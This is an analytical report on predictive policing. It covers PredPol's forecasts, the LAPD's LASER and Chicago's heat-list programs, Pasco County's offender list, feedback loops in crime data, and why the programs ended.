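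Total arrests in each division stayed the same or fell slightly on days when the software was used, but arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled in all three divisions. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to the software's choice of places with more crime. Arrests per reported crime were about equal in two divisions, and in Foothill they were lower in the software's boxes (8.5% against 14.9%). This comparison is reasonable, but it is not a clean test of whether officers were generating the records. If an officer's own discovery counts as a crime and leads to an arrest, it raises both the arrest count and the crime count.

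The finding on race is evidence that the software didn't make arrests in Los Angeles much more racially skewed than they already were. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show the arrests were fair. The software's maps were compared with those of an analyst who also worked from police records, and the racial shares would match if both maps sent officers to neighborhoods that were already overpoliced. The data also excluded stops and searches that didn't end in arrest.

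The trial could not have detected a runaway loop, because the software's maps and the analyst's maps drew on the same police records. The trial randomly assigned each day to one map or the other, so any extra crime that officers found on a software day would have been in the analyst's records the next morning. A growing distortion would therefore have affected both sides of the comparison. To detect a loop, researchers would need to keep some areas off the software's maps for months and then compare how the records had changed there and elsewhere.

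The doubling of arrests inside the boxes would not have changed later forecasts much either. The forecast used only burglary, car theft and theft from cars, so a drug arrest in a box did not change the next day's ranking.

### The dispute over which records went in

This last point is the core of PredPol's objection to the Oakland study. In Mic's 2016 article *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, gave as the reason that police can enforce drug laws selectively. Brantingham and colleagues add that most forecasts of this type use crimes that victims report. Any loop would then pull patrols toward places where residents call for help.

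Kristian Lum, co-author of the Oakland study, replied in HRDAG's list of answers that this defense misses the point, because arrests and citizen reports both depend on how thoroughly crime is documented in each neighborhood. More crime is documented where police pay more attention or residents report more. She added that if crime reports were representative and only arrests were skewed, police would have to know about drug crime equally well everywhere but make arrests only in poor and minority areas.

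The Bogotá simulation supports Lum's claim about bias, but not the claim of a runaway loop. An error that comes from uneven reporting won't grow unless patrols change what people report.

PredPol's defense also depends on whether police departments followed the company's advice, and some did not. The Markup found nearly 9,600 predictions of drug offenses in Piscataway, New Jersey. Many of the city's other predictions were for drunk driving and traffic offenses, the same general category that Jabri found rising with police presence. Asked about the drug predictions, MacDonald said that the company tells agencies to leave out offenses without clear victims but that agencies make their own decisions. Piscataway is therefore one of the more likely places for a real loop, but the police chief called the software "a useless tool", and it is unclear whether officers followed its maps.

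### What the real predictions looked like

The Markup's 2021 analysis is the largest public study of forecasts that PredPol delivered, and it covers February 2018 to January 2021. The reporters divided each jurisdiction into census block groups, areas of roughly 600 to 3,000 people, and counted the predictions in each. In 32 of the 38 jurisdictions, the most-targeted block groups had a larger share of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. In 28, the least-targeted block groups had a larger share of White residents. In 27, the most-targeted block groups had a larger share of low-income households.

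These counts of jurisdictions make the pattern look stronger than it was within a typical jurisdiction. The median correlation between a block group's predictions and its population was 0.16 for Black residents, 0.14 for Latino residents and −0.26 for White residents. Some places didn't fit the pattern at all. In Farmers Branch, Texas, many predictions were for the parking lots of shops in richer, Whiter neighborhoods.

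MacDonald replied that the targeted areas got more boxes because their residents reported more crime. The Markup had no independent measure of crime, so its analysis can't rule this out. It does show that the forecasts followed existing police activity. In all eleven departments that released detailed arrest data, the most-targeted block groups already had more arrests per person than the jurisdiction as a whole. In Salisbury, Maryland, the rate was nearly seven times as high.

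In all 11 departments, the arrest rate in a predicted area was about the same on days with a prediction as on days without one. If the forecasts were driving arrests, the rate should have been higher on days with a prediction. A weekly comparison in ten departments also found only weak correlations. Possible explanations include officers ignoring the predictions, as they did in Plainfield, and patrolling those areas just as heavily on other days. Still, this is the only direct look at the question across many cities, and it found no sign that the forecasts added arrests.

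According to The Markup, a 2018 study led by one of PredPol's founders found a similar disparity. It calculated that the software would have given Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrol as White residents. The researchers had a modified version that reduced the gap but was less accurate. MacDonald said the company did not adopt it because it would have reduced protection for the neighborhoods with the most victims.

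### Field tests since 2025

Newer field evidence is mostly about hot-spot patrols in general. Daily Maverick's *Evidence-based policing offers hope for transformative change in law enforcement in SA* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in four police station areas of Cape Town. Violent crime fell more than five times as much in the patrolled hot spots as in areas with ordinary policing. The pilot adds to the evidence that patrols deter crime, but it did not test forecasting software. In the National Academies' workshop proceedings, *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), a speaker still recommended randomized trials to validate place-based forecasts. The most recent study of the loop itself, by Semsar and colleagues, is another simulation.

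There is good evidence from many cities that PredPol's forecasts reproduced existing patterns of policing. Runaway growth has been proven in the urn model, but no field study appears to have established it in a working police department. For burglary and robbery, the evidence suggests that patrols reduce the number of recorded crimes, and those records direct later patrols. The risk of runaway growth is greater where departments added drug and traffic offenses, and those are also the places with the least data.

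Testing for growth would be fairly easy. The Markup's predictions are dated, so a researcher could check whether they became more concentrated over three years. The published totals cover the whole period and don't show this. With patrol logs, the researcher could also see whether boxes that officers visited rose in the ranking faster than similar boxes they skipped. Mohler and colleagues suggested in 2015 that future models should include patrol times and locations.

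But nearly every department refused to release its patrol logs, and many said they could no longer access them because they had stopped using the software. Even Plainfield's crime reports didn't record whether an officer had discovered each incident or a member of the public had reported it, so nobody could use them to compare the two. The argument from continual correction relies on someone noticing the errors, and there is little chance of that without these records.

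## Los Angeles and the PredPol software: who noticed, what ended it, what replaced it

PredPol grew out of work with the Los Angeles police. According to The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), Chief William Bratton sent a lieutenant to the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to look for research that might help fight crime. The lieutenant found Jeffrey Brantingham, an anthropologist who went on to start the company with George Mohler. Officers in the Foothill area began using the software in 2011, and it later became available in all 21 of the department's areas.

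The pressure for a review came from outside the department. According to MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can't measure PredPol's effect on crime*, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a local group that campaigns against police surveillance, published a critical report in May 2018 and asked the inspector general to investigate. On July 24 the Board of Police Commissioners, the five civilians who oversee the department, held a special hearing where the coalition, the American Civil Liberties Union and residents spoke against the forecasts. Three weeks later the board ordered a review, and the results came out in March 2019.

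### Why the department could not judge its own program

To judge PredPol, the department had to know at least how long officers spent in the boxes on their maps. It had two systems for counting this, and their totals differed. In the first, which ran on software from the data company Palantir, officers entered a code when they reached a box and another when they left. PredPol's own system tracked patrol cars by GPS. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) compared the totals for each area. In Devonshire, the Palantir system recorded 3,877 hours for the year and PredPol's recorded 901. In Harbor, the Palantir system recorded 9 hours and PredPol's recorded 373. Officers who forgot to log out would raise the Palantir total, and officers who forgot to log in would lower it.

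The GPS figures also had problems. The two boxes where officers spent the most time in January 2019 (across 458 and 189 visits) both contained police facilities, so the system probably counted officers coming to work as patrols. Those two boxes also accounted for 30% of all visits longer than an hour. The system recorded five visits of more than ten hours, but the officers' logs showed that they were answering calls elsewhere.

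According to the Palantir figures, patrol time in the boxes rose 41% from 2017 to 2018, while vehicle crime, the only kind the department was then using PredPol to forecast, fell 3%. The reviewers rightly declined to draw a conclusion from this. Some of the recorded increase in patrol time could be due to better logging, and many things besides patrols affect car theft.

The GPS data are more useful as evidence of how officers treated the maps. Cars made 24,247 visits to the boxes that January, and about 74% lasted less than a minute. Most were probably officers driving through. Visits that short probably didn't add many crimes to the records or prevent many, so these figures give little support to either the critics' claim of a runaway feedback loop or the company's claim of deterrence.

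Better logs would not have fixed how the department measured success. It used the fall in recorded vehicle crime, and the software also based its forecasts on recorded crime. The inspector general recommended keeping police buildings out of the target areas, reconciling the two systems, publishing regular figures and looking for independent evaluations. These were sensible steps, but almost all of them were about measuring patrols, and none would have changed how crime was measured. The inspector general also found that the busiest boxes were mostly commercial areas, but did not examine who lived around them. When The Markup did this later, it found that the Los Angeles neighborhoods with the most recommended patrol time were poorer and more heavily Latino than the city as a whole.

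Unreliable logs also rule out the filter that Ensign and colleagues proposed, because it depends on knowing where officers have been. In Devonshire, the two records of officers' locations differed by a factor of four.

### LASER and its list of chronic offenders

The same review covered a second program, Operation LASER, which targeted gun violence. It began in the Newton area in September 2011 and had spread to 16 areas by 2018. Analysts used a map of past shootings and other violent crimes to draw zones around the densest clusters, and kept each zone for at least nine months. Federal grants provided about $900,000, of which $413,000 went to Justice & Security Strategies, a research firm that helped design LASER and also evaluated it. The firm credited LASER with a 56% drop in Newton's homicides, from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012. That figure covers only one area over one year, and the inspector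 general knew of no later study.

Recorded officer time in the zones totaled 138,498 hours in 2018, but 51% of it came from empty parked cars. The department counted these on the theory, which may be true, that even a parked police car deters crime. But three of the areas had a zone that included a police facility, and cars parked there supplied up to about a third of the citywide total. Violent crime fell 5% inside the zones and 4% outside them. In six of the 13 areas the reviewers compared, the zones did no better than their surroundings.

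LASER's other half was a list of at least 12 "chronic offenders" in each area, whom officers were supposed to seek out. A person got five points for each of several factors, such as gang membership, being on parole or probation, and past arrests for violence or with a handgun. Each "quality police contact" in the last two years added one point.

That last item creates a more direct feedback loop than PredPol's. Officers look for someone with a high score, stop that person and fill in a card, and the card can raise the score. Department staff told the reviewers that only cards involving a gun counted, but no document they supplied defined what "involving a gun" meant. Some people on the list had between 20 and 45 points from contacts alone.

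In practice, the list was too disorganized for the feedback loop to have had much effect. Of the 637 people in the database, 112 had no points, apparently because some areas picked names on officers' recommendations and ignored the scoring. Among those with a detailed score, 44% had one arrest for violence or none. Officers who tried to find someone on the list, including for parole and probation checks, failed about 70% of the time. But for about half of the activity in the database, the Office of the Inspector General couldn't tell whether LASER had prompted it, so the number of stops the list caused is unknown.

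The reviewers also checked the list for racial skew. Latino people made up 53% of the list and 49% of the department's arrests for violent crime, and Black people made up 31% and 34%. Comparing the list with arrests is a weak test, because the arrests may themselves be skewed.

The department stopped using the list in August 2018, within weeks of the hearing, but did not tell the public until March 2019. Meanwhile, it drafted a new version that dropped the points for gang membership and police contacts, ended the minimum number of names, and let people appeal. Dropping the points for contacts would have ended the feedback loop, so this draft came closer to a repair than anything else in the Los Angeles record.

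In April 2019, without waiting for a test, Chief Michel Moore told the commissioners that officers would give up the bulletins and go back to tracking people on parole or recently out of jail, as Courthouse News' *LAPD Says It Will Dump Data-Driven Policing Tools* reported. A few days later, about nine months after the hearing, the department ended LASER altogether. Its spokesman called the data "inconsistent" and said the department wanted to reassess them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders* (2019).

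### Two explanations for the end of PredPol

PredPol lasted another year. At the April 2019 meeting, Commissioner Dale Bonner asked why the department couldn't pause its location forecasts until someone had evaluated them. Moore answered that dropping PredPol would put officers at a disadvantage. UCLA graduate students asked the commissioners to reject the research behind the software because Brantingham had helped create the product he was evaluating. Their objection was reasonable, since the only evaluations of PredPol that the inspector general could cite were the two studies of the Los Angeles trials, by Mohler and colleagues and by Brantingham and colleagues, and PredPol's founders co-wrote both. In October, 450 academics signed a letter that the coalition had organized against the software.

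Moore ended PredPol in a memo dated April 15, 2020. His reason, as quoted by BuzzFeed News, was that the pandemic had frozen new contracts and forced every city department to cut spending. He told reporters the software would have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Hamid Khan of the coalition rejected this explanation and said the community's organizing had ended the program.

Moore's account is plausible, since city budgets were collapsing that month. The inspector general had noted a year earlier that the company was providing the software free, so the cost Moore mentioned was presumably for a new contract. Moore had also refused even a pause in 2019, when the pressure was already strong, which counts against Khan's account. But the campaign had produced an official finding that nobody could show the program worked. Moore would have found it harder to cut a program with proven results,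 even to save money. Most likely, the campaign made PredPol hard to defend, and the budget crisis then prompted Moore to end it.

On either account, the end of PredPol in Los Angeles had little to do with the proxy. Moore didn't say that recorded crime was a poor guide to crime. The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020) reports him as saying that the department's analysts had similar tools for the time being. The coalition thought the data were tainted, but it wanted the forecasts gone and opposed attempts to reform them.

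### The Indianapolis adjustment

PredPol's founders had meanwhile measured the problem themselves and worked out a way to reduce it. In a 2018 engineering conference paper, *A penalized likelihood method for balancing accuracy and fairness in predictive policing*, Mohler, Raje and colleagues fitted a PredPol-style model to Indianapolis crime records from 2012 and tested it on records from 2013. Each day the model flagged the 50 squares with the highest expected crime. Black residents would have received one and a half to two and a half times as much patrol per person as White residents, and Latino residents two to four times as much.

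A model of this kind normally picks the settings that make the past crimes most probable. The researchers subtracted a penalty from that score, so the model maximized

log-likelihood − χF, with F = Σ (pₘ − pₘ′)².

Here pₘ is the share of group m that lives in a flagged square on an average day, and the sum runs over every pair of groups. If 2% of one group and 1% of another live in flagged squares, that pair adds 0.01², or 0.0001, to F. The researchers set χ, the weight on F, to 100 million, so a gap of one percentage point added a penalty of 10,000 points. To give the model a way to reduce the penalty, they also let the expected crime in each square depend on how many Black, Latino and White people lived there.

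The penalty made patrols nearly even for robbery and car theft, but for aggravated assault and burglary, Black and Latino residents still received 20% to 35% more patrols than White residents. The penalty also made the model less accurate. The researchers measured accuracy as the share of crimes in the flagged squares divided by those squares' share of the city's area, and the original model scored 30% to 250% higher than the adjusted one. The adjusted model still scored between 6 and about 15, where 1 is no better than chance. Human analysts in the Los Angeles trials had scored below 3. The two cities aren't strictly comparable, but the adjusted forecast may well have been better than what departments had before they bought any software.

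MacDonald, PredPol's chief executive, told The Markup that the company did not adopt the change because it would leave the neighborhoods with the most victims less protected. This is a serious concern, and the paper raises it too. If minority neighborhoods have more recorded crime because police make biased arrests there, the change moves the forecast closer to the truth. If those neighborhoods really have more victims, it moves patrols away from people who need them. The penalty pulls patrols toward equal shares per person whatever the true crime rates are, so it was a repair only in the first case.

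The company had no measure of crime that could show which case applied. MacDonald relied on victims' reports, but federal surveys found that victims reported only 40% of violent crimes and less than a third of property crimes in 2020. People earning $50,000 or more reported crimes 12% less often than people earning $25,000 or less, so reports somewhat exaggerate how much more crime poor neighborhoods have. That difference is small compared with the two- to fourfold difference in patrols, but choosing only the top 50 squares can turn a small difference in records into a large one in patrols.

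The company's decision not to send the study to its clients is harder to defend. MacDonald justified it by saying that academics had done the study independently of PredPol, but two of them, Mohler and Brantingham, sat on the company's board. A police department or city council could reasonably choose for itself between accuracy and even patrols, but only if it knows there is a choice. The adjustment would also have been awkward to sell, because it needs data on race, and PredPol had long told customers that leaving out race ruled out civil rights violations.

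One competitor, HunchLab, did change its product. Its creator, Robert Cheetham, said the company worried about the feedback loop and tried to deal with it by evening out the number of predictions each neighborhood received. This is some evidence for the argument from continual correction, since a developer saw the fault and acted before anyone forced him to. There seem to be no published tests of how well the change worked.

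### How outsiders got the real forecasts

Until 2020, independent researchers had only PredPol's published formula to work with. A page on the Los Angeles police website accidentally exposed the real forecasts. Its links to the department's PredPol reports led to a cloud storage space that anyone could open without a password. Reporters at Gizmodo found the storage space, which also held forecasts for dozens of other departments, and they and The Markup downloaded its contents on June 8, 2020, and again the following January. By then they had 7.8 million predictions for 70 jurisdictions, including some for oil theft in a Venezuelan oil field and protests in Bahrain.

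MacDonald objected that the analysis rested on reports "found on the internet" and called the data incomplete and partly wrong. He did not dispute that the reports came from PredPol. Most of the errors he described were predictions from outside the contract dates, and the reporters had already removed those. He offered the reporters free use of the software on public crime data if they would drop the leaked reports, and they declined.

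Outsiders therefore first saw the actual forecasts nine years after Los Angeles began using them and almost two months after it stopped. They might never have seen the forecasts without the unsecured server. Activists in at least six cities did not know that their police used the software, and a sheriff's office in Louisiana refused to confirm that it did. Publication brought little response from the departments. Only one of the 38 departments in the analysis, in Elgin, Illinois, expressed concern about the racial gap, and it had already stopped using the software.

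### Why other cities quit

By late 2021, only 15 of those 38 departments were still customers, and two of the 15 were paying for software they no longer used. Most of the reasons on record for leaving were about whether the software was useful. Milpitas, California, signed up in 2013, and a year later a police lieutenant called the software "time consuming and impractical" and found no evidence of a significant drop in crime. Police in Tracy, California, said it wasn't the program they had thought it was. West Springfield and Piscataway also left because they found it unhelpful or couldn't judge whether it worked.

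This partly fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about markets, since customers stopped buying a product that didn't help them. But they were reacting to wasted time and money. A forecast that helped officers make arrests might have kept its customers even if it sent too many patrols to poor neighborhoods. The market gave PredPol a reason to make its product more useful or easier to use, but almost no reason to correct its measure of crime.

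Santa Cruz, California, is the clearest exception. It began a pilot in 2011, and the police halted it in 2017. In June 2020 the city council banned predictive policing and facial recognition because of the harm to Black and brown residents, according to the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's *Letter to LAPC Regarding Data-Informed Community Policing* (2020). The police had already stopped using the forecasts, but the ban made it harder for a later chief to bring them back. Pittsburgh's mayor also cited racial bias when he said in 2020 that the city had suspended its hot-spot forecasts, even though the field experiment there had found that the patrols tended to reduce violent crime.

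All of these departments abandoned the software, and there is no record of any of them asking for or receiving a better measure of crime.

### Los Angeles after PredPol

Los Angeles replaced both programs with the approach described in its police department's guidebook, *Data-Informed, Community-Focused Policing in the Los Angeles Police Department* (Hackman, Medina and colleagues, 2021). Analysts use the past year's crime and other data to pick "Neighborhood Engagement Areas", places with both crime and little community involvement. They also make density maps, which treat each recorded crime as a blurred dot and add the blurs together to show where crimes cluster. The department can then send officers to those clusters.

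Some of this responds to the inspector general. The department now records officers' locations automatically, partly to evaluate the results later. It also holds commanders responsible for both public trust and crime figures, and a survey of residents at least doesn't depend on what patrols record. With good location data and the separate file of calls from the public, the department could in principle check whether patrols are distorting its crime records.

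But the police still use maps of recorded crime to decide where officers go. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition argues that the new program is LASER under another name, with "micro geographic locations" in place of hot spots and people on parole in place of chronic offenders. The coalition wants to end all policing of this kind, so it has little reason to look for improvements. It is wrong to suggest that nothing changed, but it is right on the central point, because Los Angeles abandoned the software while entrenching its proxy, recorded crime.

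An ordinary hot-spot map is not necessarily safer than PredPol. In the Baltimore simulation by Semsar and colleagues, a map based on one year of data drifted less than PredPol, but a map based on one month was less accurate and less even. The effect of the switch in Los Angeles therefore depends partly on how far back its analysts look. The guidebook describes both yearly reviews and rapid responses to sudden spikes.

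SpotCrime (2026), a company that turns police data into public crime maps, complained in June 2026 that the Los Angeles Police Department had removed block-level locations from its open data while moving to a new records system. SpotCrime's business depends on those data, so it is not a neutral source. Without the locations, nobody outside the department can check whether crimes occurred in the places its maps marked, the test The Markup used on the forecasts in Plainfield.

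### Where the software went

PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in March 2021. MacDonald called "predictive policing" a misnomer, and the company moved toward monitoring officers on patrol. In August 2023 the chief executive of SoundThinking, which makes the ShotSpotter gunshot detector, told investors that SoundThinking was negotiating to buy parts of Geolitica and move its customers to SoundThinking's own "patrol management" product. SoundThinking had already hired Geolitica's engineers, according to a WIRED report quoted in Techdirt's *ShotSpotter Looking To Compound Bad Cop Tech Ideas* (2023). SoundThinking had also bought HunchLab in 2018, as the digital-rights group EFF pointed out, so the two main competitors were ending up in one company.

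The product these customers moved to may be better than PredPol, and partly fix its problems, if it kept HunchLab's method of evening out predictions. If it simply ranks places by recorded crime, the old approach has become entrenched under a new name. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor who studies these systems, predicted in 2021 that large vendors would keep selling forecasts as part of bigger data platforms, without calling them predictive policing, and that journalists and academics would find them harder to isolate.

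In August 2025 the British government announced plans for an AI-based map to forecast where crime is likely to happen in England and Wales. It wants the map in operation by 2030, combining data from police, councils and social services. The data from outside the police could provide a check on the forecasts that PredPol never had, if it includes events the police did not record. If it mostly describes people and places that the authorities already watch closely, the map will repeat PredPol's error.

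## Lists of likely offenders in Chicago and Pasco County, and what stopped them

In 2012 Chicago's police department began using the Strategic Subject List, also known as the heat list, to rank people by their estimated risk of becoming a "party to violence" within 18 months, meaning the victim or the offender in a shooting. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built the model with $3.8 million in federal grants.

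According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), the model scored everyone whom the police had arrested at least once in the previous four years for any offense, including speeding. By July 2018 that came to 399,412 people. The model was meant to predict who would be shot, but it could not score gunshot victims with no arrests, because the department gave identifying numbers only to people it had arrested and fingerprinted.

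The fifth version had eight inputs. Three were counts of the person's arrests for violence, illegal weapons and narcotics. Two were counts of how often the person had been shot and how often they had been the victim of an aggravated battery or assault. The others were age at the latest arrest (younger people scored higher), gang affiliation, and whether the person's involvement in crime was rising or falling.

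The model treated all arrests alike, whether or not they led to a conviction. If police arrested a man for carrying a gun illegally and a judge dismissed the charge, the arrest still raised his score. A high score could bring a "custom notification", a home visit in which police and community workers warned the person and offered help. Under department rules, people who had received such a visit could face harsher charges the next time police arrested them. From March 2015, officers also wrote scores into arrest reports. So an arrest on a charge that was later dismissed could lead to a visit, closer police attention, another arrest and a higher score.

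Some evidence suggests that the program led to more arrests of people who were not guilty. The model could not distinguish such arrests from real offenses. Jiao (2020), in *Patrolling the Future*, an undergraduate thesis at Duke University, studied the district where the home visits began in July 2013. People there who were eligible for the list were 2.07 times as likely as similar people across the district's boundary to be found not guilty of every charge in court. People with earlier drug arrests accounted for most of the difference. Jiao found no increase in arrests that ended in a guilty verdict and no fall in crime. The study covers only one district, and its police may have differed from those in neighboring districts in other ways.

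### Six versions and one evaluation

The first version of the model was much simpler. For each person, it counted homicide victims who had previously been arrested with that person or with one of that person's co-arrestees. It added up these links over five years and gave recent ones more weight.

The research institute RAND evaluated the department's use of this version in *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), which followed the 426 people on the list that commanders received in March 2013. The department would not choose names at random, so the researchers could not run a randomized experiment. But its staff had edited the list by hand, and some districts had few high scorers, so some people with scores similar to those of listed people were not on it. The researchers weighted the records of these unlisted people until, as a group, they closely matched the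 listed people in age, arrests and past contact with police. They then compared the two groups over the following year, adjusting for remaining differences.

Listed people were no more or less likely than the matched group to become victims of a homicide or shooting. They were 50% more likely to have at least one contact card, the form that officers fill in after a stop. Police were also 2.88 times as likely to arrest them for a shooting, although this estimate rests on only nine arrests, against five in the matched group. Homicides across the city fell by about four a month when the list was introduced, but the decline had begun before then. The researchers found falls at least as large when they reran the test as if the list had started in any of the six previous months.

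The model picked out people in danger. That year, 0.7% of the people listed died by homicide, compared with 0.003% of Chicago residents with no criminal record. But only three of the city's 405 homicide victims were on the list, so even a perfect intervention with everyone listed could have prevented very few deaths. In practice, commanders received almost no guidance on what to do with the names, and nobody mentioned the list in more than two-thirds of the management presentations the researchers watched.

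Police told the researchers that after a shooting, they looked at people on the list as possible suspects. This may have helped them solve shootings, but it also makes the model's accuracy harder to judge. The Chicago Police Department said the last version of the model predicted who would become a victim or an arrestee in a shooting or homicide. Detectives who start with the list will tend to arrest more of the people on it, and each arrest counts as a correct prediction. Checking the model's predictions against who became a victim is a better test, because that doesn't depend on whom the police suspect. The police claimed in 2016 that the list included three out of four shooting victims and 80% of the people arrested over shootings, but a commentary in the AI Incident Database noted that nobody had independently verified either figure.

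RAND's study appeared online on August 12, 2016. Five days later, the Chicago Police Department replied in *CPD Welcomes the Opportunity to Comment on Recently Published RAND Review* (2016). The department called the findings "no longer relevant" because they concerned version 1 and it was now using version 5, which it said was "more than 3 times as accurate". It also correctly pointed out that RAND had studied the effects of using the list, not the accuracy of the model.

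The revision may well have been an improvement. The Illinois researchers had found that a person's own history of being shot, attacked, or arrested for violence or weapons mattered much more than links to homicide victims. Saunders and colleagues cite the developers' figure that 29% of the top 400 people on a later list were involved in gun violence within 18 months. But adding a person's own arrests also made the feedback loop more direct, because any arrest that resulted from being on the list could now raise that person's score.

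Nobody outside the project could check whether version 5 was better. Andrew Papachristos, the sociologist whose research had inspired version 1, said people wouldn't know what was working until the police disclosed how names got onto the list and what officers did with them (Bryan, *CPD's 'Heat List' Should Be More Transparent, Police Researcher Says*). The department released a version of the list only in 2017, after a newspaper sued for it (Chicago Sun-Times, *CPD decommissions 'Strategic Subject List'*, 2020).

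The inspector general later found that neither the department nor RAND had ever evaluated versions 2 through 5.

| Version | In use | Main inputs | Outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | From August 2012 | Arrests alongside people who later died by homicide | RAND studied the effects of using it, not its accuracy |
| 2 to 4 | Between 2012 and 2016 | Shared arrests still counted in version 3 | None |
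| 5 | By August 2016 | The person's own arrests and victimization, age, gang affiliation | None |
| 6 | January to November 2019 | Much the same, without narcotics arrests or gang affiliation | RAND reviewed the program in 2019 |

The inspector general also found that the department had not updated anyone's score between August 2016, the month the police dismissed RAND's findings as outdated, and January 2019. People who stayed out of trouble kept their old scores, and people arrested for the first time had none. The freeze interrupted the feedback loop because new arrests could not change a score. But version 6 then used the previous four years of records, which included every arrest made during the freeze.

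In Chicago, revising the model gave the department a reason to ignore the only evaluation it had, though the argument from continual correction relies on revision to fix faults. RAND needed a year to observe the pilot and more than two years after that to publish, and by then the department was using a model four versions newer. An operator that revises its model faster than anyone can test it can always call the evidence outdated. Developers who release untested revisions of AI models can do the same.

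Version 6, which dropped narcotics arrests, came closest to fixing the problem. Those arrests depend heavily on where officers look, as the Oakland data suggested, so leaving them out probably removed some of the distortion. But version 6 still did not separate convictions from other arrests. Officers had also misunderstood the scores throughout. In version 5, 16.3% of people with a score were confirmed gang members, but one district commander guessed 95%, and an intelligence officer thought all of them were.

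### Why Chicago stopped

The department shut the program down on November 1, 2019. A spokesman attributed the decision to RAND's latest review, according to the Associated Press' *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims*. The RAND researchers did not have detailed information about the formula, but they thought it might identify people at higher risk of being shot. However, the scores went out of date quickly and took a long time to update, which made them a poor fit for police work.

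Money was also a problem, because the federal grant ended on September 30, 2019, after a one-year extension. That January, the department still had no plan for running the model without the grant or the Illinois researchers. When it told the inspector general in August that it intended to stop, it had not obtained the model from the researchers.

The National Academies' *Person-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), part of the proceedings of a 2024 workshop, includes a third explanation from the law professor Andrew Ferguson, who said that community organizing had been essential to ending the programs in both Chicago and Los Angeles.

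The grant best explains the timing. Even with a very favorable review, the department would have had no money set aside and no copy of the model in October 2019. RAND's review helps explain why the police did not look for other funding. The role of organizing is harder to assess. Years of criticism made the list notorious and probably less attractive to save, but none of these accounts links the 2019 decision to a particular campaign, and the department had kept the program going through the worst of the publicity.

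In *Person-Based Predictive Policing*, a presentation at the same workshop, Hollywood gave another sign that the department had lost interest. He had worked on RAND's evaluations and said the police never managed to build the last version of the list into their operations. They stopped work on it and had RAND evaluate their real-time crime centers instead. He also thought the public had misunderstood the list, which mostly predicted who would be shot, and feared it more than they should have.

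Chicago's police department abandoned its list without replacing arrests with a better measure of involvement in violence. The custom notifications program continued after the scores were dropped. People whom the police refer to it for other reasons may still face harsher charges, which had been one of the list's more serious consequences.

### Pasco County

The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, began its program in 2011. It produced a list of about 1,000 "prolific offenders" who, according to the office's manual, had "taken to a career of crime" and were unlikely to reform. Hollywood said the office scored people on their arrests and on suspicions against them, then lowered the score for age and for time since the last arrest. He thought it debatable whether this was a true prediction technology, since it combined a simple point score with the staff's judgment. The office also used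 school grades, school discipline and adverse childhood experiences to flag children as "at-risk", according to Southern Legal Counsel, a law firm that sued it for records.

Deputies then visited the people on the list. *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024), an account from the Institute for Justice, which represented four residents in a lawsuit, describes deputies looking for reasons to cite the people on the list and their families. These included long grass, missing house numbers, unvaccinated pets and tinted car windows. One deputy wrote in an email that the goal was "to get them to move away or go to prison". Another listed helping to get people evicted from 13 addresses as his main achievement of the year.

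This could create a loop even if the people on the list behaved no worse than anyone else. Suppose two teenagers behave identically but only one is on the list, and each visit has a 2% chance of ending in an arrest. After 50 visits, the listed teenager has a 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, chance of at least one arrest. The other gets no visits and so has none of these arrests. An arrest would raise the listed teenager's score and restart the count of time since the last arrest, so the rule that should let people drop off the list would work least well for those whom deputies visited most. In Los Angeles, the offender list gave points for police contacts, which had a similar effect.

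The 2% is only an illustration, but one family's account shows the number of visits could be much higher than 50. Robert Jones, one of the four plaintiffs, said deputies came to his home hundreds of times between May 2015 and May 2016, according to FOX 13's *Pasco Sheriff’s Office settles lawsuit over controversial data-driven policing program*. His son had gone onto the list after a fight at school. In that year deputies arrested the son 16 times and Jones six times, including once over uncut grass and once over the house numbers on a home he was renting. Some of the son's arrests may have had nothing to do with the visits, so we can't use them to measure the loop.

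Jones's family may not have been typical, either. Hollywood cites a federally sponsored assessment that found little further police action, on average, after the first visit and letter. There could still have been a small group that deputies visited constantly, which is what a loop of this kind would produce. To check, researchers would need to compare each person's visits with later changes in that person's score. When the Florida branch of the Council on American-Islamic Relations asked for the program's data with names removed, the sheriff's office refused to release anything. A state appeals court ruled the refusal unlawful.

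The program began in 2011 but drew little attention outside the county until the Tampa Bay Times published an investigation in 2020. The four residents sued in 2021, and the sheriff's office fought the case for more than three years before settling just before trial in December 2024. In the settlement, the office admitted that deputies had violated the Constitution by going beyond what any visitor may do at a person's door, interfering with the plaintiffs' family relationships, and interfering with their liberty without due process. The office agreed to pay $105,000 and never to bring the program back, and a federal court can enforce the agreement.

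The sheriff's office described the settlement differently in public. It told FOX 13 that settling was "strictly a financial decision", because a trial could have cost millions, and that the case concerned only four individuals. It added that a court had found its written policies constitutional and that it would "never apologize for keeping our community safe". The point about cost is believable, but it doesn't explain away the admissions the office signed.

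Pasco County, like Chicago, abandoned its program without changing the proxy. The three admissions concern what deputies did at people's homes, not the score, so the sheriff's office could have signed all of them while still believing that its list identified the right people. A lawsuit of this kind can stop a program more firmly than Chicago's expiring grant did, because the sheriff can't restart it when the budget improves. But constitutional law gives a court no reason to ask whether arrests and suspicions are a good measure of who will commit crimes.

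### The European ban and predictive stops in the United States

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits and characteristics to assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime. The ban doesn't apply to systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime when that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime. Hollywood told the 2024 workshop that the EU had banned person-based predictive policing, but the ban is narrower than that.

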